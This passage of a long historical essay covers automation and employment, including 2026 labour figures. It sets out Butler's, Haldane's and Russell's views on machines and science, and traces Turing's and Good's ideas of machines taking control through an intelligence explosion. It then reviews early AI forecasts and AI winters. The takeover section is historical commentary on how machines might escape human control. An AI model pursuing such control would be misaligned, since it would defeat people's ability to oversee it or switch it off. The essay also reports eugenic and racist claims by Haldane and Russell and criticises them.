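The commission thought that demand determined how many people were out of work, but that technology had a large influence on which people were. It recommended that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public service jobs, and guarantee families a minimum income. These proposals were close to the memorandum's, although the commission had rejected its diagnosis. Fifty years later, President Obama's White House studied AI and was more cautious. According to MIT Technology Review, it favoured training and higher minimum wages but thought a universal basic income would mean "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining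 employed".

### People and horses

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), by Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, gives what is probably the most common reading of this history among economists. The long-run fear that machines would leave large numbers of people permanently without work did not come true, but workers did suffer losses in the short run, and for some these lasted the rest of their lives.

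Their explanation for the long run is that machines in the early nineteenth century could take over only a limited range of human activities. A power loom could weave, but people still had to build, repair and watch it and keep the accounts. Mechanization therefore destroyed some jobs and raised the demand for others, including many that nobody had foreseen. This is a good reason to doubt that similarly limited machines will cause mass unemployment, but a much weaker one when machines can also do the repairs and the accounts.

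In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, wrote that people would lose their importance in production much as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived. The history of the horse is troubling for optimists because, by 1900, new technology had been increasing the demand for horses for seventy years. Their numbers grew for most of the nineteenth century as railways spread, since goods and passengers had to be carried to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960.

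The railway replaced the horse only on long journeys, whereas the engine in a tractor or lorry could replace it almost everywhere. Leontief's example and the explanation given by Mokyr and his colleagues therefore both depend on how many of the worker's tasks the machine can do, which past employment figures cannot show for a new machine.

People have advantages that horses lacked. They can retrain, and they often want a human being to teach their children or nurse their parents. They are also customers and voters, and some of them own the machines. As Ricardo had seen, however, owning machines protects only the owners.

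People who think past technology helped workers can still be pessimistic about future employment. By Clark's estimates, workers were the winners of the industrial revolution, but MIT Technology Review quotes his forecast of an "ineluctable increase in the number of people with no marketable skills".

### The figures for late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, close to what the automation commission had seen in 1966. A rate that low gives no sign that technology is putting people out of work on a large scale, but it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the latest fall to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely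 strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, and another called it "shockingly weak" because so few firms were hiring.

It may also be too early to take reassurance from a low rate while the economy is growing. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) describes research by Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs, which finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation.

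Goldman Sachs also counts the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. The total between May 2023 and October 2026 was 208,000, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Over the same years, construction employment rose as companies built data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI runs. Goldman estimates that the affected parts of the construction industry have added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than they would have on the normal trend.

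Subtracting one number from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because they measure different things. The 208,000 includes only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, and leaves out posts that firms quietly decided not to fill. It averages about 5,000 a month, while in June Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The 319,000 is an estimate rather than a headcount, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished. A copywriter laid off in Chicago is also unlikely to take one of them as an electrician in Louisiana.

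Companies' explanations are also unreliable. Lichtenberg cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI had not become less capable in the meantime. Employers may have made their cuts early, or they may have become less inclined to blame AI.

The losses are clearer among particular groups, as the 1966 commission would have expected. Goldman's economist Pierfrancesco Mei studied people who had lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI since 2025. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Using records going back to 1979, Mei found effects of similar size in earlier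 waves of technological change. In those waves, the workers' pay also grew more slowly for years afterwards. Older workers are again finding it harder than younger ones to get another job.

For young people, the problem seems to be getting a first job. Researchers at Stanford University, using payroll records, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people their age in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The researchers think firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so these losses would hardly appear in a count of layoffs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman itself said in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".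 In an October memo, however, the bank said they were spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

The figure closest to Ricardo's worry is workers' share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

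Most of this decline happened before AI could have contributed much to it. Fortune (2026) reported that, on the same measure, workers' share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains behind high profits largely to ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment that came before the AI boom.

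The last year's fall is harder to dismiss as part of the long decline. Workers' share of gross domestic income fell by 6.6 percentage points in the 45 years to 2025 and by another 1.8 in the next 12 months. A single year can mislead, and profits vary more than wages do, but Daco sees no reason for the fall to stop at 50%. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he recalls that a few large firms also took most of the early gains from the internet boom of the 1990s. Wages rose once cheap software had spread to everyone else. AI needs far more expensive equipment, and a few companies own most of it.

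## Butler, Haldane and Russell on machines and the future, 1863–1924

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who kept sheep in New Zealand, proposed destroying every machine on earth. He argued that machines would otherwise replace the human race, a broader fear than that of the Yorkshire croppers, who had attacked the machines that were taking their jobs. Butler had been reading Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, and he applied its theory to steam engines.

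Sixty years later the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane brought up Butler's idea at the start of *Daedalus*, a lecture on the future of science, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a reply, *Icarus*.

### Machines as the next species

Butler published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". It was one of several letters about Darwin's theory that he wrote to the paper, according to Taylor and Dorin's history of ideas about evolving machines.

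Butler begins by observing that machinery, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, had developed far faster than any plant or animal. In Darwin's theory, natural selection preserves the creatures best suited to their surroundings. Butler thinks usefulness to people has the same effect on machines, since people copy and improve the useful ones and abandon the rest. He concludes that inventors are breeding a new kind of being, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

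Butler predicts that people would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects them to live comfortably, because the machines would depend on them for food, repairs and help reproducing, and could not eat them as people eat sheep. But he sees more and more people spending their lives tending machines, and he wants "war to the death" declared at once. He argues that if people can no longer do without machines, their slavery has already begun.

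That answer is too convenient, because it treats a practical objection as evidence for the theory. People can depend completely on something without being ruled by it, as a village depends on its well.

Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon; Or, Over the Range* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a country that has given up most machinery. About 500 years before his visit, a learned treatise had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines were dangerous. The civil war that followed is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won it with the most advanced weapons available, including several they invented during the fighting. They quarrelled for several years over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen liked, and finally destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit that just included the mangle.

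The traveller translates part of the treatise as *The Book of the Machines*. Its imaginary author fears "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. He asks readers to compare twenty million years of conscious life with what machines have done in the last thousand. He wants to destroy machines that he admits are harmless, because he thinks people will be unable to destroy them later.

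The *New York Times* editorial of 1903 also compared the development of machines with evolution, and concluded that a flying machine might take millions of years. Butler's character was much more accurate about how fast machines would improve. But rapid progress in making engines stronger is poor evidence that they will one day think, and he never explains how greater strength would lead to thought. His main argument is that consciousness has arisen once before, on a planet that had none.

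"The Book of the Machines" also answers the objection that machines are not alive. Machines cannot reproduce without human help, but red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines also have no will of their own, but the treatise questions whether the engine driver has one either. He stops the train where his employers tell him to, and he obeys them in return for food and warmth, much as the engine needs coal to run.

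These replies are ingenious, but the treatise's best argument does not require machines to be alive. Anyone who uses inferior machines falls behind his competitors, so everyone has to keep improving their machines. Meanwhile, most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothes for less money. In this way "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", without a battle or even a clear moment of decision. Čapek's robot manufacturers later face similar pressure from their customers.

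A second Erewhonian writer disagrees. He regards machines as "extra-corporeal limbs", or detached parts of the human body. In his examples, a spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of the memory, and a train is a boot that five hundred people can wear at once. If so, machines could not replace people, because they are parts of people. His one worry is that machines will make life too easy, so that weak people survive and pass on their weakness.

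The comparison works well for a spade, which stops when the digger does. It is less convincing for a machine that controls itself. The first writer has already mentioned one such machine, the governor of a steam engine, which adjusts the engine's power without the driver's help.

### How seriously Butler meant it

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters of Butler's novel made fun of Darwin. On 11 May 1872, Butler wrote to Darwin to apologize for the misunderstanding and called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and then put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer could defend nonsense.

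Samuel Butler's hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended religious belief by comparing it with what people know of nature. Such an argument from analogy infers that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. Samuel Butler distrusted this method. He describes a steam engine as eating, breathing and having a pulse, and a careless reader may then believe that it will also have descendants.

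Butler had good reason to play the idea down, since he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had insulted. He also kept returning to it, rewriting the 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and expanding it again for *Erewhon*. But he may have reused it simply because he thought it was a good joke.

Better evidence comes from an article Butler sent to The Press in 1865, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). There he calls it "a mistake" to treat machines as living things that will triumph over mankind, and blames the error on "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. He presents machines as limbs instead, as the second Erewhonian writer does. In a 1901 preface, he wrote that this view had led him to the theory in his later, serious book *Life and Habit*.

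Butler also gives a broad hint at the end of the treatise in *Erewhon*, where its fictional author makes an argument that Butler must have found ridiculous. The fictional author says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors, a million years ago, had been anything but human. He feels the same about his descendants, and therefore wants the machines destroyed. Butler accepted Darwin's theory and so believed that his own distant ancestors had not been human.

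Butler almost certainly did not expect the machines to win, so citing him as an early prophet of AI can be misleading. But some of the reasoning he invented for a joke is sound. His fictional treatise argues that steam power had allowed the population to grow, and that taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the population with no additional food. Anyone who wants to abandon a technology after millions of people have come to rely on it faces this difficulty.

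### Haldane's case for Daedalus

Haldane had fought in the First World War and taught biochemistry at Cambridge. He read *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924) to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 4 February 1923. The American edition went through nine printings between April 1924 and June 1925.

Haldane begins with two memories. The first is of a battle in 1915, in which great masses of black and yellow smoke seem to tear up the earth. Among them he can see a few "irrelevant looking human figures", and soon there are fewer. He suggests that an observer could easily take the shell-bursts for the combatants and the men for their servants. In a battle three years later, the men would also have been running from tanks. The second memory is of three Europeans leaving a dance in India to look at a new star. Haldane wonders whether it was an inhabited world whose scientists had carried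 out "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity.

These scenes are part of the case against science, and Haldane asks whether Butler's "even more horrible vision" might be correct, in which people are reduced to parasites on machines that eventually displace them. He says a survey of science may help answer this, but the survey is mostly about biology, and he never properly answers Butler.

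Haldane thinks a sufficiently universal protest could still stop scientific research, because science is recent and medieval opinion had made it almost impossible. But he does not expect such a protest, because capitalists will protect the scientists who make them money, nations want the advantages of research, and the British Labour Party had put support for research in its programme. He thinks even a collapse of civilization would probably only delay the problem for a few thousand years.

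He also expects people to get used to almost anything. He writes that every great invention in physics or chemistry, "from fire to flying", has struck someone as an insult to a god, while inventions in biology cause disgust. Even so, he thinks a biological invention tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual. His example is milk. People who had never heard of dairy farming would be revolted to learn that others squeeze a fluid from a cow and drink it, yet Europeans find the practice natural and even charming.

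This is a fair warning against trusting disgust, but it cannot show that a particular invention is safe. People also objected to some things that really were harmful, and a list of inventions that became popular omits those cases.

Haldane's hero is Daedalus, whom he calls "the first modern man". Daedalus helped to produce the Minotaur, which Haldane treats as an experiment in genetics, and caused the death of Minos, a son of Zeus. Yet no god struck him with a thunderbolt or chained him to a rock. Haldane concludes that a scientist need not concern himself with gods. Daedalus did lose his son Icarus, but Haldane supposes that the death "must have weighed lightly" on a man who had already murdered his nephew. In Ovid, however, Daedalus weeps before the flight and curses his inventions after it.

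Haldane presents his longest forecast as an essay written by a rather stupid student 150 years in the future. In 1940 a scientist creates a purple alga that takes nitrogen from the air and doubles the wheat harvest. Food prices collapse, which ruins the farming nations. Then a strain escapes into the sea and turns the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months. Some plankton become able to digest it, the fish multiply, and everyone has enough to eat. In 1951 the first child is produced by ectogenesis, Haldane's term for growing a baby outside a human body, and eventually fewer than a third of British children are born in the ordinary way.

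The student describes the jelly as an odd episode that turned out well. Enthusiasm exceeded control, and nobody in the story caused the happy ending.

Haldane was less cheerful than this suggests. He admitted that his dreams might be bad ones and that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers. His hope rested on a theory that morals improve because science makes existing injustices worse until people can no longer bear them and end them. He thought chemists and engineers had done more than idealists to bring about the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War, by making war so terrible. He wrote that "it may take another world-war or two" to convince most people that they need a world state.

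People can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it, as with the crashes of early flight. Haldane concedes that another war might make world government impossible for a couple of thousand years, then remarks that this is a negligible period to a geologist. Near the end he admits that people can take such a long view only briefly.

### Russell's reply

Russell had spent part of 1918 in prison for writing against the war. In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), he says he would like to agree with Haldane, but long experience of statesmen has made him sceptical. He expects science to "promote the power of dominant groups" rather than make people happy. He fears that rashness may kill whole populations, as it killed Icarus.

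Russell's argument starts from instinct. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find, and their descendants, domestic dogs, overeat when food is plentiful. People similarly inherited instincts for power and rivalry that suited a world with feeble weapons. Science has changed the world faster than these instincts can change, and he considers too much fighting a serious danger, unlike too much eating.

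Russell thinks people have used the extra output of industry for three purposes in turn: a larger population, greater comfort and finally war. Nations fight over coal, iron and oil because they need them to make arms, and they need arms to secure more coal, iron and oil. He doesn't expect greed to produce a sensible compromise, because he believes the richest businessmen care more about beating a rival than about money. He compares them to two football teams, which could score many more goals by cooperating but want to win.

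The most original part of the essay is about organization. Russell defines the *intensity of organization* to which a person is subject as

the proportion of that person's acts which some group determines by its orders or advice

and a community's intensity as the average for its members. A peasant who owns his land, cannot read and keeps his children at home scores low. A railwayman scores high, because his managers direct his work, his union decides when he strikes, a party chooses the candidates he can vote for, and the state decides what his children learn. The telegraph and the railway made this possible. Before them, a distant governor or ambassador had to act on his own judgement, since orders took too long to arrive, and a ruler who disliked the result might have to start a civil war. Now the ruler can send an order by wire and troops by train.

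This proportion would be hard to measure, and Russell does not try. It is useful because it shows how a technology can reduce people's control over their lives without any machine disobeying them, since in Russell's account they lose that control to other people.

Russell and Haldane both thought that science increases human power for good and evil, and both wanted a world government. Their main disagreement was over whether disasters would teach ordinary people to demand one. Haldane expected that they would. Russell thought the same inventions that cause the disasters also help rulers control what ordinary people think. He did not trust scientists to solve this problem either. He suggested that a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance to make them kind, but the physiologists would first have to inject themselves. Otherwise they would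 make their fortunes by injecting soldiers with a substance to make them ferocious.

Russell puts most of the blame on collective passions, meaning hatred and rivalry towards other groups. He considers a selfish man less dangerous than a public-spirited one. This is the weakest step in the essay, because public spirit also led people to build the sewers and hospitals that he credits with saving lives, and the orderly world he hopes for would require a good deal of it.

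Russell proposes a bleak remedy in which one power, perhaps the United States, might conquer or dominate the world, suppress the first half-dozen revolts, and gradually become less cruel once it felt secure. He gives little reason to expect it to become less cruel, and the idea is hard to reconcile with his view of rulers. In his final sentence he wonders whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable.

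The title does not suit the argument very well, because in Russell's essay the rulers choose the height and the passengers fall.

### Eugenics and race in the two essays

Both essays rest partly on eugenics, the belief that society should breed better people by controlling who has children, and both contain racist assumptions presented without argument.

Haldane mocks the eugenic official as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer. But the future student he imagines reports that civilization would have collapsed because "less desirable" people were having more children, and that ectogenesis prevented this by letting society choose a few superior parents. Haldane offers no evidence that these people were inferior or that their fertility threatened anything. He also treats a preference for European women's looks over those of southern African women as one of the great advances in human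 history, and says that some races have yet to make it.

Russell calls reducing "imbecility" by compulsory sterilization "a most desirable object". He divides the world into white and "uncivilized" races, fears that birth control will leave white people outnumbered, and imagines African mercenaries exterminating them. He wants a world government partly because it might reduce the birth rate of what he calls subject races. This is also a fear of replacement, but by other human beings, made possible by medical technology.

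Russell foresaw how officials would abuse such powers. He predicted that governments would begin by sterilizing people they called imbeciles and later treat opposition as proof of imbecility. He also noted that reformers always imagine people like themselves running their reforms. He could have applied this to his own world government, which would decide which races should have fewer children.

### How their forecasts turned out

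Few of the forecasts have a date, and none has a probability. The table includes those specific enough to compare with later events.

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane: within 400 years, windmills power England and store surplus energy as hydrogen | Wind supplies more than a quarter of Britain's electricity, but hydrogen stores very little of it | Half right, and far ahead of schedule |
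| Haldane: nuclear energy is unlikely to be commercial | Nuclear power stations have sold electricity since the 1950s | Wrong |
| Haldane: a child grows outside the body by 1951 | The first baby conceived outside the body arrived in 1978, after a normal pregnancy | Partly right, but too early |
| Haldane: factories replace farms within about 120 years | Farms still produce nearly all food | Due in the 2040s, and unlikely |
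| Haldane: in the next world war nobody will be behind the front line | Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in 1939–45 | Right |
| Russell: governments become more powerful over the next 50 years | Dictatorships spread in the 1930s, and democratic governments also grew | Right |
| Russell: broadcasting becomes a powerful means of propaganda | Governments used radio this way in the 1930s and the Second World War | Right |
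| Russell: governments gain the power to sterilize people | Germany passed such a law in 1933, and several other countries had one | Right, though some American states already did it |
| Russell: one group establishes a world government by force | Nobody has | Wrong so far |

In Haldane's energy scheme, rows of metal windmills would feed high-voltage mains. On windy days, power stations would use the surplus to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, liquefy the gases and store them in insulated underground tanks. On calm days, the stations would recombine the gases to generate electricity. Haldane correctly argued that the tanks should be huge, because heat leaks in through the surface and a big tank has less surface for each gallon it holds. He claimed that a reservoir 100 yards square and 60 feet deep would lose less than a thousandth of the proportion that evaporates from a tank two feet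 on each side. With equal insulation, it would lose about one sixty-fourth of that proportion, so he must have assumed thicker walls or made a mistake.

Haldane had much less to say about nuclear energy, though the first atomic bombs were only 22 years away. He dismissed its commercial prospects in one sentence, on thermodynamic grounds that he said he could not easily summarize. He found it easier to imagine scientists accidentally blowing up their planet than producing nuclear electricity for sale.

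Haldane knew that forecasters could be too timid. He recalled that in 1902 the novelist H. G. Wells had expected ridicule for suggesting that aeroplanes might be useful in war by 1950. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and air forces were fighting by 1914. Haldane suspected that his own predictions would look equally modest, but his biological ones have mostly taken longer than he expected.

Russell's predictions were more accurate, partly because more of them described what was already happening. Governments had grown enormously during the war, Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922, and newspapers were stirring up hatred of foreigners. Predicting that such trends will continue takes less luck than guessing what scientists will discover. But Russell was also right about the mechanism, since the dictators of the 1930s relied on radio, centralized schooling and fast transport.

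The war of 1939–45, which killed tens of millions of people, was a harsh test of Haldane's theory of moral progress. Governments may have learned something from it, since it persuaded them to found the United Nations, a stronger body than the League of Nations, though far short of a world state.

### From Butler to Turing and Good

Neither Haldane nor Russell expected machines to think. By 1951 working computers existed, and Alan Turing returned to Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way "mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

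Turing got from Butler the idea that machines would take control, but changed how they would do it. In *Erewhon*, people gradually hand over power to machines, which need not be clever, in exchange for cheap goods. Turing's machines would overtake human thought. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected the strongest opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and joked that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

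Turing's tone was playful, like Butler's, but he did not call the idea absurd. In another BBC talk that year he said that if machines surpassed people, they would almost certainly do so within the next thousand years, which was "remote but not astronomically remote". Butler's characters had talked of ten thousand years or more. Turing also thought people might keep the machines in their place by switching off the power at strategic moments, though they would still feel humbled.

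The mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected each machine to design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

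Good's idea fills the largest gap in Butler's story. Butler's machines need people to reproduce, as clover needs the bumblebee, so he could joke that they would treat their human servants well. Once machines can design and build their successors, they no longer need people. Good wrote in the *Speculations* that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

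Yet Good drew the opposite practical conclusion from Butler's machine-breaker. The Erewhonians wanted to act against the machines early because they might not be able to stop them later. Good wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," provided that it was docile.

Good's first step is hard to dispute, since a machine much better than any human designer could presumably improve on a human design. The explosion needs a further assumption about how the gains change from one generation to the next. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20, however many redesigns there are. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no such limit. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition does not determine how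 the gains would change or how long each redesign would take.

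## What AI researchers promised, and what arrived

In other papers Good did put dates on his ultraintelligent machine. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

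Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down these forecasts and many others for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organization. He wanted to test the common view that AI researchers have overpromised so often that people should discount their current predictions. Their record is also a good test of premature enthusiasm in general, because the field's founders set deadlines for their predictions.

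### The perceptron, chess and "any work that a man can do"

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. The *New York Times* reported on 8 July that the Navy expected the program to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself claimed that people could build brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". A second *Times* report, on 13 July, was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the machine, the Mark I Perceptron, as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

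A perceptron multiplies the signal from each sensor by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. Whenever it answers wrongly, it changes each weight:

new weight = old weight + (right answer − answer given) × input

Here yes counts as 1 and no as 0. After enough corrections, the machine can tell cards with a mark on the left from cards with a mark on the right, which is roughly what Rosenblatt's program did for the reporters. That was far short of walking and talking, but the idea was good. Today's AI models are vastly larger networks that also learn by adjusting weights to reduce their errors, and they can see, talk and write, though nobody has shown that any of them is conscious.

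Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon presented them in a 1957 talk, and the two men published them in 1958. The best known was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" by 1968 if the rules allowed it to compete (quoted in full on AGIRecord, a website that collects AI forecasts). They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

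AI researchers had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1968, but that year the best programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years late. Many early researchers had believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand human intellect as a whole. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win fulfilled the prediction without bringing the broader understanding that had made it exciting.

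The theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years but was little known outside the field. A theorem of undoubted importance did not come until 2026.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces the remark to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also thinks the forecast is less extravagant than it sounds, because Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a worker can be worth employing even if somebody else is better at everything. If a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person but only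 twice as much nursing, it makes sense to use the machine for bookkeeping and employ the person as a nurse.

That qualification softens the forecast about employment but hardly changes the technical claim that machines would be *able* to do all of it. Machines still can't do so 46 years after the deadline.

### How many researchers believed it

Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he found that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. The most extreme quotation is probably the least reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the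 moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field is a better guide to general opinion. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% thought it would take 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. But some of the early hopes had failed by 1972, so researchers may well have been more optimistic ten years before. Muehlhauser could not settle this, since most early papers on AI contain no forecast and researchers with doubts had less reason to publish them.

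### How disappointment worked

Machine translation was one of the first hopes to fail. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers thought the problem might be solved within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government, known as ALPAC, found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Good translation software reached the public about half a century after the 1954 demonstration.

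A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy". People saw a simple program work and supposed that an intelligent one would follow. Langley's quarter-size Aerodrome had misled people in a similar way. In AI, the usual obstacle was combinatorial explosion. A program with ten possible actions at each step must consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead, but a hundred billion billion to plan twenty.

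In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks. The easiest example is a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. To answer yes when either input alone is 1, each weight must be greater than the threshold, *t*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. The two weights therefore add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

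A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can do this easily. Even so, the proof, which was correct about a small machine, helped to delay work on larger ones, and funding for neural network research dwindled to almost nothing. The official verdict was that researchers had to abandon the whole approach. The sociologist Olazaran attributes that verdict to the growing authority of symbolic AI, a rival approach that relied on explicit rules. Researchers revived neural networks in the late 1980s, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems descend from them.

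In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency, DARPA, reduced its AI funding around the same time. These cuts are usually called the first AI winter, though historians disagree about how severe it was. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dates the end of the field's first "spring" to 1974, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from 1975 as boom years, because promising applications kept overall funding up.

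Those applications were expert systems, programs that used hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programs of their own. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks most of this enthusiasm was about useful products rather than human-level intelligence.

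But specialists know much that they cannot put into rules, and somebody has to rewrite the rules whenever the business changes. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and fast enough. Many of the companies closed, and Japan's project ended in 1992 far short of its original aims.

AI researchers had seen this coming. At a panel discussion in 1984, close to the height of the boom, Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. His warning, which was about money, went unheeded. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already explained why such warnings are hard to heed. He recalled that when money was scarce, researchers were "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Exaggerated claims brought in grants,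 and the next committee then judged the work against those claims.

### Dreyfus and the other early sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people do not think by searching through lists of possibilities. A good chess player senses which part of the board matters before calculating any moves, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence from its context. Dreyfus thought programs built from explicit rules would stall because they could do neither.

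Muehlhauser had expected a weak argument but decided that Dreyfus was "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus at the time, and often misrepresented him when they did. They were delighted in 1967 when a chess program beat him, but the game had little bearing on his argument about how people think.

Dreyfus did make himself easier to criticize. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s. His claim has held up well for those programs but not for digital computers in general, since today's models run on them and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. These models learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

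Mortimer Taube, a librarian who wrote a book against AI in 1961, made a worse argument. He claimed that intelligent machines were ruled out by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

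Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made better predictions than either the enthusiasts or the critics. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which no single component did anything a person could easily describe. Two years later he wrote that imitating networks of nerve cells had "a long-range future" but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

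At the same 1961 meeting, Minsky bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs called such predictions "nice bets" but wanted to know when they would be settled and whether he would still be alive. Pierce went on to chair the ALPAC committee. By the time he died in 2002, machines routinely read print.

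### Radiologists and the forecasts of 2016

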